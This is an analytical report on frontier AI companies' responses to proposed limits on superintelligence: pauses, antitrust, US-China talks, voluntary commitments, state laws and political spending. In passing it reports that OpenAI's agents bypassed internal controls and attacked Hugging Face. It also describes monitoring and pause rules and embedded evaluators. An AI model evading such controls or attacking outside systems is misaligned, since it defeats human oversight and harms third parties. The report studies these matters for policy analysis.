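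OpenAI's permanent safeguards probably cost more. The 20% in the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* refers to monitoring the company introduced in August. If this means 20% of the computing for the runs it covers, a year of monitoring takes as much computing from those runs as stopping them for 73 days would. OpenAI has also delayed its stock market listing, saying it wants to continue its safety work, while Anthropic listed in November. OpenAI may have other reasons for the delay, but it is at a disadvantage against a rival with an extra $81 billion.

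Anthropic did not match OpenAI's first pause. The Next Web reports that the company pointed to its 186-page risk report and called a pause unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) instead treated the episode as a contest of nerve. The simple game leaves out the possibility that a company thinks only its rival is dangerous, and so has no reason to stop when the rival does.

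So a leading company can stop alone for a week or two and stay in business, but that is weak evidence that it could stop for good. OpenAI stopped to repair a leak, which was in its own interest, and it always meant to reopen. Giving up superintelligence while Anthropic and Google continued to pursue it would be a very different sacrifice.

The pause left OpenAI better able to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

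### The lawsuit over slowing down

In a stag hunt, a company can most easily find out what a rival will do by asking, but competition law makes this risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

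It makes some sense for customers to bring such a case, because they pay for models that improve quickly and would get less for their money if the companies agreed to improve them more slowly. But American law generally requires proof of an agreement, and it is not enough by itself that Amodei, Altman and Musk all publicly called for the same thing in the same week.

Two days before the suit, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been working with both rivals on safety. A judge would probably have little objection to engineers comparing ways to contain an agent, but an agreement to postpone better models would be harder to defend because it restricts what the companies compete to sell.

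Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety. OpenAI's *AI policy window* also promises to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

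Altman is probably right about shared safety research, and Amodei is probably right about limits on speed. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman himself had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. A careful lawyer would want a waiver for that sort of plan.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the voluntary slowdown that some of the companies prefer, because they would have to agree on it with each other. The ban that campaigners want would largely avoid this problem, since companies can obey a statute without making any agreement.

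### The United States, China and the United Nations

In the week of OpenAI's second pause, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), a Scripps News report, put the technology executives' appeal to the UN in the same headline as the Sanders bill, which would have forbidden Altman's main project. Shared standards would mostly govern how companies build advanced AI, so they wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from building superintelligence.

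The Security Council can impose obligations on every country, but the United States and China can each veto them. Any binding limit therefore depends on those two governments, which have agreed on rather little:

| 2026 | What the two governments announced | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September summit | To share information on AI dangers, hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents | Any limit on what either country may build |
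| November talks in Shenzhen | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and China of keeping AI "always under human control" | What the guardrails are, and who would check them |

The September announcements appear in Condon's report and in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The November remarks come from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

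In his September essay, Amodei ranks possible agreements on AI by how hard they would be to reach. He thinks the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Washington and Beijing have not announced even the easiest of these, and a prohibition on superintelligence would go beyond all of them.

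The incident channel might still help. If each government hears about the other's accidents, both may find racing alone less attractive, which would lower t. But accident reports wouldn't reveal a secret training run, so they would do less to assure either side that the other had stopped. Amodei welcomes the channel and also wants the United States to maintain its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The controls protect the American lead if the talks fail, but they could also convince China that the United States means to race.

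This record shows that a treaty is a long way off, but not that China would refuse one, because Washington has not publicly offered a limit. "The Chinese won't pause" is a prediction, and Trump's remark about brakes suggests that his government isn't eager to test it.

### Promises to stop if conditions hold

Companies could also reassure one another through conditional commitments, which are promises to stop or slow down if stated conditions hold. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project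 succeeding within two years.

Altman's principles of April 2026 don't repeat the promise in OpenAI's charter to step aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. But the charter was still on the company's website in late June and still included the clause, so it is unclear whether the promise holds. In the new principles, Altman promised to be open about "when, how, and why" they change.

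The condition for OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it may already have been met. Some industry leaders talk of AGI as arriving now, and OpenAI's closest rivals are seldom more than a few months behind or ahead. OpenAI would only have to decide that one of them was ahead and sufficiently careful, and no outsider can make that decision for it. Keeping the promise would also be awkward, because antitrust authorities tend to scrutinize such arrangements between main rivals. It would end the race without preventing superintelligence, since the project OpenAI helped would continue.

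A later commitment has had more effect. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "critical" level of danger needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. In August, OpenAI admitted that it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities, which was arguably enough to trigger this rule. But the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

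OpenAI's most precise and most modest trigger for a pause applies to individual training runs and tests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the training run or test involved.

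| Commitment | What would activate it | Could an outsider tell? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter: stop competing and assist | A careful rival is likely to reach AGI first | No, because OpenAI judges the rival and the odds |
| OpenAI's framework: sufficient safeguards during development | A model reaches the "critical" level | Only if OpenAI discloses its assessment |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule: pause the run | Staff can't dismiss an alert within 30 minutes | Possibly, with access to the records |
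| OpenAI's November pledge: never build superintelligence | Building it would surrender human control | No, because nobody has defined a test |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise: pause or delay new models | Its protections fall behind its models | Partly, from risk reports and embedded evaluators |
| Amodei's promise: stop | Anthropic no longer believes safe AI is possible | No, unless the company announces it |
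| Meta's older policy: stop development | A system is too dangerous for the available safeguards | Only if Meta discloses its assessment |
| Hassabis and Amodei: favour a pause or slowdown | Other developers join in | Yes for the announcements, but not for compliance |

Only the last commitment is conditional on rivals stopping, and it is the vaguest about what the speaker would then do. Most of the others depend on a company's judgement of its own models. Rivals can't rely on a promise if they can't tell whether its condition has been met, so such promises do little to raise q.

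During its September pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer that couldn't make the safety case would have to stop, without anyone needing to prove that a threshold had been crossed. OpenAI admits that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration.

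Outsiders may soon be able to see more of what happens inside AI companies. After Anthropic committed in September to accepting embedded evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and can talk to employees. Anthropic moved first without any guarantee that others would follow, and its closest rival did so within weeks, which is the cooperative outcome of a stag hunt. But a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by stopping, and when OpenAI stopped in the summer, Anthropic carried on.

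With the outside assessors, a company could make a more useful promise, to stop work on superintelligence on a fixed date if named rivals signed the same promise and let the same inspectors check all of them. The signatories would probably need a waiver, and the promise would address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states only if China's laboratories joined. But a company that would stop if its rivals did would risk very little by signing, since the promise would bind it only once they had signed too. None of the leading companies has published such a promise.

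## Whether the declared goals explain the companies' resistance

A company that won't promise to stop even if its rivals do may want superintelligence. Other possible explanations are that it has committed to buying too many chips to change course, that it distrusts its rivals, or that it dislikes regulation of any kind. These explanations predict different behaviour, so the companies' responses to proposed limits can help distinguish them.

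Leaders who believe that superintelligence will do great good have reason to oppose a ban on it, even one that covers every rival and leaves every product on sale. They have no particular reason to oppose milder rules, such as a duty to report accidents, and might welcome rules that make superintelligence more likely to turn out well.

A company with large financial commitments would probably resist any measure that threatens its sales, whether or not the measure mentions superintelligence, and its suppliers probably would too. A limit set far above present models would probably worry the company less than a pause starting next month.

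Fear of rivals should make a company refuse to stop alone but accept, or even ask for, a rule that binds everybody. General dislike of regulation should make it fight modest rules as well as drastic ones and prefer promises to laws. If that dislike explains the resistance, firms with no interest in superintelligence should behave the same way.

| Explanation | Ban on superintelligence that binds every rival | The same ban in one country | Modest safety law |
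| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in great benefits | Oppose | Oppose | Accept or support |
| Money already committed | Oppose if it threatens sales | Oppose if it threatens sales | Oppose if it is expensive |
| Fear of rivals | Support | Oppose | Accept if rivals must obey it too |
| Dislike of regulation | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |

Companies' responses to a ban that bound all their rivals would best show why they resist, but no government has offered one. A company could oppose a ban in one country for any of the four reasons, so its opposition would reveal little about which ones it had. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from modest laws, which companies have had real chances to support or defeat.

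### Silence about the statement and the bill

The *Statement on Superintelligence* was aimed at a handful of companies, and none of them is known to have answered it formally. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) named Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies pursuing superintelligence, and reported no reply from any of them. Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team two weeks later, though nothing suggests it meant this as a reply.

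The Sanders bill got a similar reception. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it, but no leading company is known to have taken a public position. The think tank ITIF attacked the bill but doesn't speak for OpenAI or Google. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. This is the closest a chief executive has come to answering the bill, though he addresses the idea of a stop rather than the bill's text.

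It is tempting to read this silence as hostility, but a bill with almost no chance of passing gives a company little reason to speak, whatever it thinks. Suppose that a company which hated the bill would stay silent 80 per cent of the time, and a company which didn't mind it 90 per cent of the time. Someone who started out thinking that the two were equally likely would, after hearing nothing, put the chance that the company hated the bill at

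0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47 per cent,

which is hardly any change from 50.

### The White House accord

The companies were quicker to sign an agreement with no ceiling in it. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the government's new name for AI of every kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

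1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
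4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord sets no maximum for training compute, capability or speed, so a company could follow all four recommendations and still build a superintelligence. It is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

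Little in the accord was new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already had several of these practices, including internal controls of the kind that OpenAI's agents had bypassed before they attacked Hugging Face. The outside auditor and the board committee are more demanding commitments, at least if the company lets them see information that could embarrass it.

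A company with any of the four motives could have signed this accord, so the signatures are poor evidence of what the companies want. The signatories and their host also disagreed about what signing it meant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

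Some of the resistance to binding limits comes from the government that would have to impose them, so the accord's voluntary status also does not show that all the companies refused anything stronger. In September, Amodei, Altman and Musk had publicly asked for AI development to slow down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that the president turned them down two days later. He blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

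### What they did about real laws

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits. The bill would probably have covered the trillion-parameter run, but would not have forbidden it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

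A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before he signed, but OpenAI and Meta did not. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a tiny nonprofit that helped draft the bill, alleges that OpenAI wrote to Newsom to "gut" it. According to The Decoder, he says the change proposed in the letter would have exempted companies that worked with the federal government on AI evaluation from every requirement.

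OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode for Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Calvin told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was using its lawsuit against Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode's support for some of Musk's arguments in that case might explain why OpenAI asked who funded the group, but it is a much weaker reason to ask for messages about a safety bill.

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, became law in December 2025 after the governor softened it. It also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke well of the final version and said they would rather have a federal law.

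OpenAI's position on audits is more revealing, because it seems to object less to inspection than to inspectors it can't refuse. According to Axios, Bores told his followers that the company had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Yet in November 2026 OpenAI invited four outside organisations to assess its work on its own premises. A single federal audit law would avoid the nuisance of fifty different state laws, which OpenAI could fairly complain about.

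Under federal pre-emption, a federal law overrides state laws. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to relieve AI companies of state rules. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that summer, Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Roll Call (2026) reports that after such attempts had failed in Congress, Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to some federal money. In the same order, he asked his advisers to draft a national standard that would override the state laws.

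None of these laws would have stopped anyone from building superintelligence, so a company that opposed them was not directly defending that goal, though it might have feared that small rules would lead to larger ones. For OpenAI, Google and Meta, dislike of regulation explains the record better than belief in superintelligence. That explanation doesn't fit Anthropic, which backed SB 53 and opposed pre-emption.

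### Money in elections

Companies and their leaders have also spent heavily on politics, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given before the midterm elections by developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and by individuals such as Altman, Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of that money went to groups with opposing aims.

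The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) describes its aim as defeating candidates who favour stricter regulation. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the AI super PACs want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation.

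| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million, after dropping a second $25 million |
| Meta | Its own committees, mainly for state elections | $65 million planned as of February 2026 |
| Anthropic | A nonprofit associated with Public First | At least $20 million, not to be used on elections |
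| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| A group of OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future | More than $200,000 promised |

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 per cent, supporting or opposing Bores, who was running for Congress in New York and lost in June. So the industry's most expensive fight of the year was over a candidate who wrote a law about safety plans and incident reports that leaves superintelligence legal.

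After that, the AI super PACs spent more cautiously. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how much the public disliked AI. A candidate known to have the industry's support might have lost votes because of it.

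### The letter from the staff

Many employees of frontier AI companies have asked for something closer to a limit. On 28 July 2026, they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the risk that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international project to develop the technology and rules for controlling the pace of that research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

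The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day and more than 1,300 later. A copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, gives the main employers:

| Employer | Signatures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Google and Meta employ far more people than the other two, so the difference in enthusiasm is even larger than these shares suggest. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267, stayed anonymous. The named signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Zhao commented that the leading laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed even the best people "on almost every metric of intelligence". The programmer Simon Willison noted that Sutskever also signed. Sutskever heads a company that exists only to build superintelligence,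 and the statement he signed asks for a means of slowing its development.

The letter doesn't ask anyone to stop, or even to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signatories want much more, including Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders bill, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and called for a pause.

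OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's endorsement was conditional. The company said it expected the world to need pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

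The US government has not agreed to the request. Trump dismissed the September appeals for a slowdown, and according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he and his allies regard the executives' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Later that month, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These are a small step towards the international effort that the staff wanted, but neither gives anyone a way to slow development.

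The letter supports the explanation that companies fear their rivals, since its signatories say this is why nobody slows down alone. It is also weak evidence against the financial explanation, because many signatories presumably own shares in the companies they want someone to be able to restrain. But they gave up very little by signing, and they were supporting a tool for slowing AI rather than a ban on building it.

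### Companies that separate the explanations

A firm can resist regulation without wanting to build superintelligence itself. Nvidia isn't known to have that goal, but it has campaigned against export controls on its chips, and Huang organised the July letter in defence of open models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to dislike rules that reduce demand for its chips. Andreessen Horowitz is in a similar position, since it invests in AI companies, and it has given Leading the Future twice as much as the Brockmans have.

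Resistance from Nvidia, a supplier, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor, doesn't show that the goal of superintelligence is unimportant at OpenAI or Meta. Both may also be indirectly defending the ambitions of companies they have invested in, since Nvidia owns a stake in Safe Superintelligence and Andreessen Horowitz has put money into it and into OpenAI. Still, their resistance would make commercial sense even if every AI company were building office software.

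Anthropic is almost the reverse case. Amodei wants to build AI smarter than Nobel laureates, and his company has enormous computing commitments, yet he asks for laws that would let the government block a training run. Anthropic didn't sign Nvidia's letter. Three days after it appeared, Amodei asked for "mandatory safety testing" and tighter controls on chips, but didn't support a blanket ban on open models, as Axios reported.

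Anthropic accepts rules on how to build powerful AI but rejects a rule against building it, which fits the belief explanation rather well. Fear of rivals also fits, since Amodei's rules would bind the other American laboratories too, and he worries about authoritarian states. Dislike of regulation doesn't fit at all. The financial explanation is harder to judge, because a company that sells to cautious businesses may profit from a reputation for safety, and Amodei's proposals would let it keep selling.

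The goal of building very powerful AI does not make companies oppose all regulation. Anthropic, which has that goal, resists regulation less than Nvidia, which does not. But none of the companies pursuing the goal has accepted a prohibition on what it is trying to build.

Brockman is the oddest case. He and his wife gave $25 million to a network that tries to defeat supporters of AI regulation. In September 2026 he signed the White House accord, and in November he and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. Perhaps he changed his mind after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which happened between the donation and the call for limits.

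The dates fit that story badly, because Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in June, before the attack, that he had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had expected his second $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, and it still hadn't arrived. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports his message, in which he said he felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction" for his colleagues, who had accused the company's leaders of trying to block regulation. He didn't write that he now favoured regulation, but he had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

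A simpler reading is that Brockman likes limits the laboratories design together and dislikes rules state legislators write. He could then fund Leading the Future and call for common limits without contradicting himself. This reading would also explain why the November proposal has no inspector or penalty. But he gave the money as an individual, and OpenAI has said that no outside political group speaks for it, so his donation is weaker evidence about the company than about him.

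Meta is a clearer example of belief, or at least of disbelief in the danger. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Meta's leaders rarely addressed extreme risks, and that Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, made the strongest public case among the major companies against worrying about them. LeCun called such worries "complete B.S.". If a company's leaders thought this, they would see little benefit in a ban, even if everyone else obeyed it. Zuckerberg's later manifesto takes some risks more seriously, but the one he fears most is concentrated power.

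The declared goal may also be partly marketing. In November 2025, when Microsoft had become the latest of several companies to rebrand its advanced AI work as superintelligence, Fortune called the term "better marketing than science". If the goal is partly marketing, a ban would affect such companies less than their announcements imply. By late 2026 this argument was weaker, at least for OpenAI, whose stated plan is to automate AI research.

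### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics suspect that the companies asking for regulation are seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The rules these companies ask for may be easier for them to follow than for their smaller competitors. The companies' warnings may also be advertising, since a product that could endanger humanity must be very powerful.

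Anthropic and OpenAI warned the world about their own models in 2026 while both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the timing looks convenient. Experts and former government evaluators said in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump has called the talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China.

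To illustrate the claim about smaller competitors, suppose that audits and testing cost every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, would spend about 0.03 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend 20 per cent and might give up. Tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, would also hurt the Chinese laboratories whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's.

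But lawmakers can exempt small firms, and usually do. SB 1047 had a $100 million threshold, and SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Amodei's proposed waiting period would hurt start-ups very little and would mainly affect companies that train the most capable models, including his own. One might expect a company trying to capture its regulator to ask for something else.

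In response to the charge, Anthropic says it has been calling for regulation for several years, since well before it had shares to sell. OpenAI points to its pauses. "People want to know AI is being developed safely," its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said, "and that starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The pauses are better evidence that OpenAI is sincere about safety than that it would accept legal limits, because a company that pauses voluntarily keeps its independence.

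A sacrifice that brings a company no obvious advantage would settle whether the company's declared goals explain its resistance. OpenAI's September pause, its delayed stock market listing and Anthropic's postponed training run may qualify, but outsiders can't tell how much the companies gave up in any of these cases.

The warnings themselves may have hurt the companies more. Subscribers sued four companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", which is awkward for him because his company needs the goodwill of a Republican government. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, which at least shows that frightening abilities can reduce sales as well as increase them.

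Employees' statements are better evidence of a company's sincerity than its spokespeople's. When Coxon left Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, agreed publicly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. It seems unlikely that he said this to attract customers.

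A company can sincerely believe in a danger, profit from warning about it, and prefer the rules that suit it. Regulatory capture explains why OpenAI and Anthropic have recast the campaigners' demand for a prohibition as a demand for testing, thresholds and waiting periods, all of which let them stay in business as frontier developers. But a sincere belief in the benefits of superintelligence would have led them to do the same.

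### How much so few cases can show

There are only about eight such companies, and they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their declared goals. Anthropic and Meta disagree about regulation, but they also have different customers, founders, investors and views of the danger. Almost any explanation fits most of the facts about so few companies, whereas a sample of several hundred would allow comparisons between companies with the same commitments but different goals.

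Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz resist regulation, though they aren't building superintelligence, and Anthropic is evidence that not every AI company dislikes safety laws. A few cases like these are enough to disprove a universal claim, but not to determine how much each motive matters inside OpenAI, where Brockman and some of his staff funded opposite sides of the argument.

It is unclear what any company would do if a worldwide, enforceable ban on superintelligence were a real possibility. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI would give up superintelligence to preserve human control, and Hassabis and Amodei have spoken of slowing down together. But the companies have only had to respond to a petition, a bill that was never likely to pass and several laws that did not ban superintelligence.

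Casar's planned bill against recursive self-improvement could be a better test, especially if some Republicans support it. It would bind all the American laboratories, so they could no longer cite one another as a reason to carry on, though they could still cite China. Opposition from OpenAI would tell us little, because it has opposed much milder laws. Anthropic has supported such laws, so its opposition would be more informative, since a general dislike of regulation couldn't explain it.
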